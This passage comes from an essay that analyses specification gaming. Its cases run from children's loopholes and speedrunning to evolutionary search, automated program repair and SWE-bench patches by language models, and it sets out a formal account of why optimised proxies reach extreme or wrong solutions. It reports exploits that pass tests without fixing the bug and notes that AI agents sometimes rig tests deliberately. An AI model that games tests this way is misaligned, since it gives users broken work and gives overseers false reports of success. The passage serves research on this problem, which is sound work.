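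Phillips concludes that, by default, people represent only possibilities that are both feasible and valuable. TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* explains that this could be a useful shortcut because immoral and irrational actions usually aren't good solutions to the problems people face. But the researchers supplied the actions, so the experiments show that people quickly dismiss immoral options, not that they fail to think of them. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because someone who rejects an option within a second may not remember having thought of it.

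### People who look for loopholes

People often find exploits when they have a reason to look. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) gives the example of a child whose mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The child piles her toys on the bed, where she can still play with them.

Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents said that 60 percent of the children used loopholes of this kind or had used them in the past. These children typically started at five or six, did it most at seven or eight, and tapered off at around nine or ten. One child, told to do some reading, read a single sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to the other one. The figures depend on the parents' memory and on what they counted as a loophole,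 although 93 percent of the parents correctly identified one in a test story.

Children have an incentive to exploit loopholes. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to rate how much trouble a child would get into on a scale from 0 to 3, and the adults rated loopholes about 0.65 points lower than plain disobedience. A pilot study with 20 children found a similar difference. In *Learning Loopholes*, a later set of four studies with 733 participants, children predicted that other children would be more likely to exploit a loophole when those children's goals conflicted with the request. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) extends this work to AI.

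Norms also limit what people gain from using a loophole. *Skirting the Sacred* reports an experiment in which 360 people judged loopholes less harshly than defiance in neutral situations, but just as harshly when the request concerned a moral matter. An adult who obeys the spirit of a rule may therefore have noticed the loophole and decided not to use it.

Tax planners look for loopholes professionally, including in import duties. The United States charges 25 percent on imported cargo vans but 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles. For years, Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with rear seats installed, declared them as passenger vehicles, and removed the seats from many of them after they cleared customs. In 2019 an American appeals court ruled that they were cargo vans.

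Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, deliberately search for bugs. In Super Mario 64, a staircase near the end goes on forever unless the player has collected enough stars. Players discovered that Mario can build up enough speed to get past it without the stars by repeatedly jumping backwards. Many speedrunning categories allow this technique, but people who play the game normally have no reason to try it.

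So the first premise describes what designers do by default, and they can do better if they deliberately look for loopholes in their own proxies. The child, the tax planner and the speedrunner all gain something from reading the rules literally, but a designer who wants the CoastRunners boat to win the race gains nothing from imagining it in the lagoon, so she has to make finding loopholes a separate task. Even then she will probably miss some, since speedrunners still find new bugs in games that thousands of people have studied for years.

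The psychological evidence for the premise is indirect. Most of it comes from people recruited online who made quick decisions about dinners, months or an invented hobby, whereas a designer may have weeks to think and colleagues to consult. The studies of chess players and engineers are closer to a designer's situation, but they also tested how people solve problems rather than how they write objectives for a machine.

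### What experts leave unsaid

A designer may also fail to rule out an exploit that she would recognise immediately. In an account collected by Lehman and colleagues, Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to work out the composition of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how waves align. The search produced layouts with very high scores, and the experimenters were delighted until an expert looked at the maps. The maps showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which the expert said could not be considered a solution "by anyone having even the smallest experience in seismic data".

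Geologists already used this criterion, so choosing it was not careless. But they presumably applied it only to layouts that looked like plausible geology, so they had never needed it to rule out piles of rubble. Their knowledge of what rock formations look like had limited the candidates before anyone calculated a score. Evolutionary search proposed candidates without that knowledge, and the score included nothing to replace it.

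The two-stage account of human choice helps explain how this happens. When people solve a problem themselves, experience limits which options they think of, and then they compare those options by some criterion. A designer who gives the task to an optimiser usually writes down the criterion. She may not notice how much her experience had narrowed the options, because the absurd ones never came to mind.

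Lehman and colleagues similarly say that fitness functions often omit experts' implicit knowledge, and that a solution may seem so ridiculous to experts that they never thought to exclude it. They add that such failures can be useful because an absurd result prompts experts to state what they had taken for granted.

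## Why the highest-scoring solution tends to be an extreme one

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that the optimiser searches beyond the solutions the designer checked and that something out there scores higher. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a semi-formal account of what can then go wrong. Let N be the set of policies the designer considers, and M the larger set the optimiser searches, which includes everything in N. U is the proxy, V is the designer's own standard of how good an outcome is, and E[U | π] is the average score to expect from policy π. Then

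π₁ = the policy in N with the highest E[U | π],

π₀ = the policy in M with the highest E[U | π],

and the problem arises when E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁].

The designer expects π₁, likes what it would bring about, and so approves the proxy. The optimiser returns π₀, the unforeseen maximum.

Arbital's example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much better it gets at compressing the data from its senses. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The encrypted strings look random and can't be compressed until the AI gets the key, which lets it compress them to almost nothing. Nobody has built such an AI, so the example shows only that Schmidhuber's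 proxy had a higher-scoring option than the ones he mentioned.

Adding policies to a set can't lower the highest score in it, because the old best policy is still there. So for any proxy U, the highest U in M is at least as high as the highest U in N. The same is true of V, so a larger search space can't make the best available outcome worse by the designer's own standard. The harm comes from using U to choose among the extra options.

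The highest-scoring policy in the search space scores at least as high as any the designer considers, but it could tie with one of them. Suppose that no two policies score the same and that the designer's options are no more likely than any others to score well. If she considers 4 out of 1,000 policies, there is a 99.6 percent chance that the best one is not among them. Real designers choose better than randomly, which lowers that chance, but real search spaces are usually far larger than 1,000, which raises it.

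Sometimes people come very close to the best solution. In *The Diet Problem*, George Dantzig (1990) recalls an early test of the simplex method, his procedure for optimising a linear objective under linear constraints. The economist George Stigler had worked out by hand a diet that met a set of nutritional requirements for $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days applying the simplex method to the same data, and found that the cheapest diet meeting the requirements cost $39.69. Stigler had not considered that diet, but it was only 24 cents a year cheaper than his.

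### Variables that the score leaves out

Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the search space and look unnatural to people. He returns to the AI that produces smiles. If the only problem were that many different things count as a smile, the AI might pick an ordinary one. But to get the most smiles out of a given amount of matter, it has to make each one as small as possible, even though the objective doesn't mention size.

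*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the standard condition that the slope of the objective must be zero in every direction at an optimum with no constraints. Otherwise, a small step one way or the other would improve the objective. A score that always rises with some quantity has no such flat point. Its maximum, if it has one, lies where a constraint stops that quantity from increasing further.

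The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He offered this as an observation, without proof. It doesn't always happen, because a variable that the objective leaves out goes to an extreme only if moving it there helps the score. A robot that packs boxes for speed alone may handle the boxes roughly, but it probably won't change their colour.

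Suppose this robot has 10 units of effort to divide between speed s and care c, so that s + c = 10. The proxy is s. The intended value is s × c, since the robot packs nothing without speed and breaks everything without care. If the robot starts at s = 2, the value is 16. It rises to 25 at s = 5, then falls to 0 at s = 10, where the proxy is highest. Raising the proxy therefore improves the result at first and then ruins it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models with people's ratings, calls this pattern over-optimisation. The value falls by only 1 between s = 5 and s = 6 but by 9 between s = 9 and s = 10, so a search too weak to reach the end would do much less harm.

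### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general version of this result. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and a person's utility U is continuous and rises with every one of them.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. For the packing robot, C = s + c − 10.
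- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous, depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- The optimiser changes the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one of those attributes slightly and use the resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the score, so the state wouldn't be final. They remark that this isn't surprising and may not even be a bad outcome.

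The second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any utility level u, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. First, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Second, some attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary, because if it fails for some u, an optimiser could raise some incomplete proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

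Diminishing returns can guarantee compactness when U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and no attribute can be increased with almost no resources. Under those conditions, it is enough that the utility an attribute adds per unit of resources falls steadily towards zero as the attribute grows. Each extra unit of a rewarded attribute then brings less utility for the resources it uses, and those resources come from attributes that are becoming scarce and therefore more valuable.

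The size of the loss depends on how low the attributes missing from the proxy can go, and it can be unlimited only if one of them can keep getting worse. In the paper's example, a system that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. If the optimiser starts from a ranking that is already good for diversity and well-being, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it began. But if no attribute can go below zero, the damage is limited. An optimiser that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20, so the loss is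 29 percent.

### When the maximum is harmless

An extreme solution is sometimes the right one. If the packing robot's work were worth 2s + c instead of s × c, the best choice would be s = 10, which is also the choice that maximises the proxy. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that some behaviour that looks like a clear failure of this kind is optimal. It describes a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares but doesn't know which one. If the left square has a 60 percent chance of being the rewarded one, each turn there is worth 0.6 on average and each turn on the other square is worth 0.4, so the robot should never visit the other square. The post suggests that such results worry people because they know the reward leaves out something important. One example would be diminishing returns, since the tenth turn on a square may be worth less than the first.

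A complete objective would solve the problem, but it has to trade off the attributes correctly as well as include them all. Suppose the packing robot's designer adds care to the proxy but weights speed slightly too heavily, scoring solutions by 1.1s + c. The score is 11 at s = 10 and 10.5 at s = 5, so the optimiser still gives up care entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the same danger in a restaurant run by an AI agent. The agent has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction, but some ways of trading off the two lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

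The shape of the proxy can matter more than the exact weights. If the designer uses square roots, so that each extra unit of speed or care adds less to the score than the one before, the proxy becomes 1.1√s + √c. Speed still has 10 percent too much weight, but the proxy's maximum is now at about s = 5.5, where the value to the person is 24.8 out of a possible 25. Diminishing returns in the person's utility make extreme solutions worse for the person, but diminishing returns in the proxy keep the optimiser away from those solutions.

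It's harder to say how much detail would be enough outside a toy example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a different model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising its expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The packing robot's designer needed much less information because her problem had two attributes and a known budget.

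Constraints can also help. If the designer requires c to be at least 4, the optimiser stops at s = 6, where the value is 24. The solution is still at an edge, but it is now a good solution. This works only if she knows that care needs protecting.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. If the proxy is suitable, every gain in score is then a real gain. A packing robot that starts with s = 2 and c = 3 is using half of its 10 units of effort, so it could raise s to 7 and the value from 6 to 21. If it were already using all 10 units, it couldn't raise s at all. They also expect it to be difficult to stop a robot from affecting a large set of unlisted attributes.

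They also show that the designer can do well by changing the proxy as the robot works. At s = 2, an extra unit of speed adds 8 to the value and an extra unit of care adds 2, so she should reward speed, then stop or switch when s gets close to 5. Changing the proxy in this way reliably improves the outcome as long as the robot wastes no resources, it changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up, and she can still change its objective. If the robot might waste resources, she can guarantee no loss only by switching it off immediately.

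The designer could also ask for enough instead of the most, for example by accepting any s of at least 5. Both s = 5 and s = 10 would then pass, and the base distribution would determine which one she gets. Yudkowsky raises a further difficulty with a thought experiment about an agent whose task is to fill a cauldron. The agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Since it maximises its expected score, it might build helpers to keep refilling the cauldron, because this raises the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The example assumes that extra precautions don't lower the agent's score.

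### Patching the objective

A designer who gets an absurd solution can rule it out and run the search again. Dantzig did this in the early 1950s, when his doctor told him to lose weight and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day and, to avoid feeling hungry, maximised the weight of his food, excluding water, choosing from more than 500 foods.

The first menu was plausible except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar, which Dantzig's data listed as containing no water. After he removed vinegar from the list, the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The official nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and his doctor explained that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig allowed himself three cubes. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day, and when he limited the bran, the computer replaced it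 with two pounds of molasses, which apparently had similar nutrients.

Dantzig's wife Anne ended the experiment. She had noticed some good ideas in the computer's menus and used them to plan a diet on which he lost 22 pounds. Dantzig told this as a funny story almost forty years later, so the numbers may not be exact. Limits like the one he set on bouillon cubes are now ordinary practice. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, an online introduction to optimisation, mentions limiting servings to improve a menu's quality.

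Bran and molasses are examples of what Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes. If a search finds that X scores best and the designer adds a penalty for X, the new best solution may be the one most like X that escapes the penalty, because whatever made X score well probably makes similar solutions score well too. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers forbid that, so it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a new drug, then to paying people to administer heroin. Each patch seems to work until the AI gains more options.

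Lehman and colleagues report two real cases of this. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but the search occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

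Lehman and colleagues also describe a collaboration between William Punch and a group of physicists looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, which served as the fitness function. The search found a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model to prevent this, and the next search found arrangements that scored extremely well but violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

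Both patches excluded one bad solution without addressing why it had scored well. Each of Krcah's measures followed a particular body part, so a creature could score by putting that part high up. Measuring the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment would have given low scores to the tower and the somersault, though it might have had another loophole. Likewise, ruling out one impossible arrangement of atoms didn't make the carbon model reliable for all other arrangements.

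According to Arbital, this problem should arise only when three conditions hold. The search must select solutions by what they achieve, so that a substitute can score for the same reason as the original. The domain must also be too complicated for the designer to list every substitute. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet this condition, because if a rule forbids playing in the centre, no other square works the same way. The designer must also be unable to state exactly what she wants. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

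Many patches succeed even in complicated domains. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over ten simulated seconds and got tall, rigid ones that gained speed by falling over. He prevented this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring. In the video game NERO, robots that should have learned to walk around walls wiggled up them instead, until the developers fixed a bug in the game's physics. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolutionary search, was given a faulty sorting program and made it always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the tests or limiting what programs could do eventually led to genuine repairs in all the GenProg cases they describe.

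Successful patches often remove what the exploit relied on. In one experiment, simulated animals had to learn which foods were poisonous, but the researchers always alternated food and poison. The search produced networks that alternated between eating and not eating, regardless of the food. When the researchers randomised the order, this stopped working. Because they had removed the pattern, they didn't need to anticipate every network that might have used it.

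Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The test's inputs never changed, and organisms evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but organisms evolved that used their speed-ups only some of the time, so many of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment, instead of predicting them from a separate test, and deleting any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

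We can't tell from these stories how often patches work. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from about 90 submissions for being surprising, and people may be more willing to submit stories that ended well. A patch also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Dantzig could easily see that 500 gallons of vinegar was wrong, but Krcah's somersaulting creatures seemed very successful until he watched them move.

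In a comment on Arbital's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximising something and then ruling out bad solutions one by one looks "totally doomed". He takes this as a reason not to build AI systems that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal, and expects most reasonable researchers to explore other designs. In reply, the entry's author suggests that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano prefers systems that choose actions by whether a person would approve of them, but the author expects these to end up maximising something too.

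## Why solutions that pass the test but miss the point are so common

Automatic program repair is one of the few fields in which researchers have counted exploits. A repair system takes a program with a known bug and searches for a code change, called a patch, that makes the program pass a set of tests. The tests are the proxy, and a working program is the goal. Since the bugs come from real projects whose developers later fixed them, researchers can compare each passing patch with the developers' fix. This lets them check premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, that most unforeseen, high-scoring solutions don't serve the goal.

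### How a repair system works

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) describes the procedure that two systems, SPR and Prophet, follow. The user supplies the faulty program, tests that it fails because of the bug, and tests that it already passes. The system runs all the tests and ranks the program's statements by how suspicious they look. A statement ranks higher if the failing tests execute it more often, the passing tests execute it less often, and it runs late in a failing test.

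The system then applies a fixed list of edits to the 200 most suspicious statements. For example, it may tighten or loosen an "if" condition, make the program leave a loop early, or replace one variable with another. It runs the edited programs against the tests and returns the first one that passes them all.

GenProg, an older system, uses evolutionary search and scores each candidate program by how many tests it passes. One of its exploits was the sorting program that always returned an empty list. Lehman and colleagues describe two more. In one, the score measured how close a program's output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran. With no correct output to compare against, the scoring function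 gave that candidate and all the others perfect scores. In the other, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

Most wrong patches are much duller than these. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Errors in the testing software had hidden that most of the reported patches didn't pass the tests. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong, each equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. According to Long and Rinard's counts from this study, only 5 of the 110 GenProg patches that did pass were correct, along with 4 of 44 for RSRepair and 3 of 27 for AE.

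Deletion works because a bug often lies in code that a failing test runs but few of the passing tests do. Removing that code gets rid of the failure, and hardly any test checks what the code was supposed to do. Kali, a system that only removes functionality, did at least as well as the three more elaborate systems. Slightly better tests would have caught most of these patches. According to Long and Rinard, adding at most two tests per bug stops GenProg from producing any patches except its five correct ones.

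### How many passing patches are wrong

A system returns only a small part of the patches it could have returned, so Long and Rinard examined the search spaces themselves, using 69 real bugs from eight open-source programs. GenProg's developers had assembled the collection, so Long and Rinard couldn't have chosen bugs that suited their own systems. They built 16 search spaces for each bug by varying how many suspicious statements were considered, from 100 to 2,000, and whether more complicated edits were allowed.

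For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of these search spaces contained a correct patch, so any patch in them that passed the tests was wrong. For 15 of the other 24 bugs, no search space contained more than one correct patch. The most correct patches for any bug was four.

Long and Rinard then ran both systems on the 24 bugs that had a correct patch in at least one search space, spending up to 12 hours on each space. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, except in the interpreter for the programming language PHP, where they were typically tens of times as common. With Prophet's standard settings, the search found 2,564 passing patches for the 11 bugs outside PHP, of which 7 were correct, or about 365 wrong patches for each correct one. For the 13 PHP bugs, it found 285, of which 18 were correct, or about 15 wrong for each correct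 one.

Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the tests. PHP comes with 8,471 tests, while the other programs have between 12 and 773. For three of the PHP bugs, the tests filtered out every wrong patch that the search tried. PHP may differ from the other programs in other ways, so it can't prove the explanation on its own, but the effect of adding two tests to GenProg's bugs supports it.

Wrong patches can be so common because each unchecked input multiplies the number of ways to pass the tests. Suppose a program should answer yes or no to each of 20 possible inputs, and the tests check 10 of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other 10, and only one gets them all right. If the search space contains one patch for every possible pattern of answers, 1,024 patches will pass, and 1,023 of them will be wrong. If the tests check 15 inputs, only 2⁵ = 32 patches will pass, and 31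 of them will be wrong.

In real programs, the number of wrong patches that pass falls much more slowly as developers add tests, because many tests check nearly the same thing. Small edits also can't produce every pattern of answers. But wrong patches still pass for the same reason, which is that they only have to work on the inputs somebody thought to test, rather than on every input.

### Why larger search spaces gave fewer repairs

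Neither Prophet nor SPR repaired more bugs in any of the larger search spaces than in the standard one. The largest space contained a correct patch for 24 of the 69 bugs, compared with 19 for the standard space. But Prophet's first passing patch was correct for only 6 bugs in the largest space, down from 15 in the standard one, and SPR's total fell from 11 to 7.

Long and Rinard explain that a larger space takes longer to search and contains more wrong patches that the system may reach before a correct one. Prophet's results in the largest space show both effects. For 11 of the 24 bugs, the first patch to pass the tests was wrong, and for another 7 the search found no passing patch within 12 hours.

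Searching more options can't lower the best available score, but here every passing patch gets full marks, so the score doesn't separate the correct patch from hundreds of wrong ones. Which patch the user gets depends on the order in which the system tries them.

### Which passing patch comes first

Suppose that one correct patch and k wrong ones pass the tests, and that the system is w times as likely to pick the correct patch as any particular wrong one. The chance that it picks the correct patch is then

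w / (w + k).

If there are 300 wrong patches and the system picks at random, w is 1 and the chance of picking the correct patch is 1/301, or 0.3 percent. If the system is 100 times as likely to pick the correct patch as any given wrong one, w is 100 and the chance rises to 100/400, or 25 percent. With stronger tests that let only 30 wrong patches through, the chance is 3 percent when w is 1 and 77 percent when w is 100. In this example, the system usually picks the correct patch only when it both has stronger tests and favours the correct patch.

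Prophet learns what correct patches look like from ones that developers wrote for other software. It records what each patch changed and how the change related to the surrounding code, then uses these features to build a statistical model that estimates how likely a new patch is to be correct. It tries the likeliest patches first. SPR searches the same patches and uses the same tests, but its designers set the search order by hand. For example, it tries changes to "if" conditions before other edits. The order alone therefore explains why Prophet made 15 correct repairs and SPR made 11, although four bugs isn't a large difference.

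Long and Rinard also calculated how often a developer would find a correct patch by reviewing up to ten passing patches for each bug. For the 11 bugs outside PHP, she would find one for 5 bugs if she followed Prophet's order, and for 2.1 on average if the order were random. For the 13 PHP bugs, the figures are 11 and 10.4, so the order hardly matters when the tests are strong.

The figure of 2.1 also shows that some bugs had few wrong patches that passed, while others had a great many. If every pick had a 0.3 percent chance of being right, ten random picks for each of 11 bugs would find only about 0.3 correct patches.

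### Exploits that are rare but easy to find

A search can return exploits even when they are rare, if they are easier to find than real solutions. Lehman and colleagues write that it's often "functionally simpler" for evolutionary search to exploit a loophole than to achieve the intended result.

Karl Sims's creatures, which fell over when he wanted them to walk, are a good example. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints in response to signals from its limbs. Walking requires suitably shaped limbs and a network that moves them in a suitable rhythm, and either is of little use without the other. Falling over only requires a tall, stiff body. A slightly taller creature presumably falls slightly faster, so the search could approach this exploit through small changes that each raised the score. Some of the creatures somersaulted as they landed, which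 kept them moving forward for longer.

The simulated animals that alternated between eating and not eating had also found a way to succeed that was simpler than the intended task. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying how neural networks learn new things without forgetting old ones. They changed at random which foods were poisonous in each generation, so that no animal could be born knowing which to avoid. An animal was supposed to look at each food, eat it, and remember whether it was poisonous. But food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last. The networks that did this had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animal sensed.

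An example with invented numbers shows how much simplicity can matter. Suppose a design has either two parts or six, each part has ten options, and a random search tries both lengths equally often. There are then 100 possible two-part designs and a million possible six-part designs. If one two-part design is an exploit and 1,000 six-part designs do the job, the search will propose the exploit in about one of every 100 two-part attempts and a real solution in about one of every 1,000 six-part attempts. It will therefore propose the exploit ten times as often as all the real solutions combined.

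Premise 3 can therefore be true of the solutions a search proposes even when exploits are a tiny share of the search space. In program repair, wrong patches had both advantages, since they were numerous and many needed only a single deletion. But the simplest solution isn't always an exploit. Babak Hodjat's signal-forwarding rules were correct, though they looked too simple to work. Sims's creatures and the alternating networks show that simplicity can favour exploits, but they don't show how often it does.

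### Patches by language models

Language models extend Prophet's approach, since they learn from an enormous amount of code that people wrote. If the arithmetic above is a fair guide, more of their passing patches should be correct. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 Python projects, and especially from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for quality. The AI system gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and writes a patch. The benchmark counts the issue as solved if the patch passes tests written by the project's developers.

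Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three AI systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8 percent) failed. The researchers then had a language model write new tests to find cases where a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and found such cases for 260 patches (29.6 percent).

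A patch can behave differently without being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11 percent of all the passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31 percent.

One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In one mode, SymPy also rejected ordinary points by mistake. The patch skipped the check in that mode, so SymPy accepted imaginary coordinates too. The developers had corrected the check instead. Like GenProg's deletions, this patch stopped a failure by removing something the program was supposed to do.

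In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used more demanding tests and found a higher share of wrong patches. A language model wrote tests for the code that each fix affects, then invented wrong patches that still passed and wrote further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent (2,184 of 11,041) of the previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked AI agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 percent to 62.2 percent.

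In one task, the program had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without converting other kinds, such as numbers. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained logic errors, while 35 handled the main case but missed others. Most of these patches look like mistakes or unfinished work, although AI agents do sometimes rig tests deliberately. They still fit the definition of an exploit, which depends on what a solution does, not on intent.

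The new tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks and found 53 in which their tests required some detail of the developers' own fix that a good alternative might lack. They corrected or removed those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn against combining rates from different studies, because each study starts with different patches and uses its own standard for what counts as wrong. They also doubt that Long and Rinard's ratios apply to language models.

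All these estimates are still far below the 95 percent of GenProg's passing patches that were wrong. Premise 3 was true of the older systems, but it seems to be false of language models on this benchmark, because most of their passing patches appear to work. Better proposed patches probably explain much of the difference, though the two groups of systems faced different bugs and tests. Language models may also have seen some of the developers' fixes during training. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which models did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench, as we would expect if they had memorised some of the answers.

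### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

A project may reject a patch that fixes the bug, because its maintainers, who decide which changes to adopt, also care whether others can read the code and build on it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 original fixes by people. The projects had already adopted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, which shows how much such decisions vary between reviewers or occasions.

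After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug still does most of what the maintainer wanted, so the share of rejected patches is not a count of exploits.

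The study made the work harder for the AI models by giving each one a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. It also made the work easier, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually require. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

### Revising a patch until it passes

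AI agents often write their own tests and revise a patch until it passes them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that compared patches for 449 tasks before and after such revision, using a separate set of hidden tests. Before revision, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the visible tests, and 50 of those (21.8 percent) failed the hidden ones. After revision, 251 passed the visible tests, and 64 of those (25.5 percent) failed the hidden ones. For GPT-4o, the share of patches that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones rose from 33.0 to 35.9 percent.

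Revision raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests, from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But the number that passed only the visible tests rose more, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o.

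## How harder search makes exploits more likely

After AI agents revised their patches, exploits made up a slightly larger share of the patches that passed. Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that the search is strong enough to reach the exploits, also covers much harder search than this kind of revision. The rarer exploits are in the base distribution, the harder the search must be to reach one.

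Suppose an optimiser takes its proposals from a language model that imitates people, and 1 proposal in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest solution. The best of n independent proposals is an exploit whenever at least one of the n is, which has a probability of

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

People usually consider about four options. Picking the highest-scoring of four would produce an exploit 0.4 percent of the time. That rises to 9.5 percent for the best of 100, 63 percent for the best of 1,000, and over 99.9 percent for the best of 10,000.

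Harder search also finds better honest solutions, but the improvement is slow. Suppose an honest solution's score equals its true value, these values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an exploit has a true value of 0.

| Proposals (n) | Chance that the best is an exploit | Average value of the best honest solution | Average value of what the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
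| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

The user does best with about 130 proposals. If each exploit did damage worth −10, the best number would be about 35.

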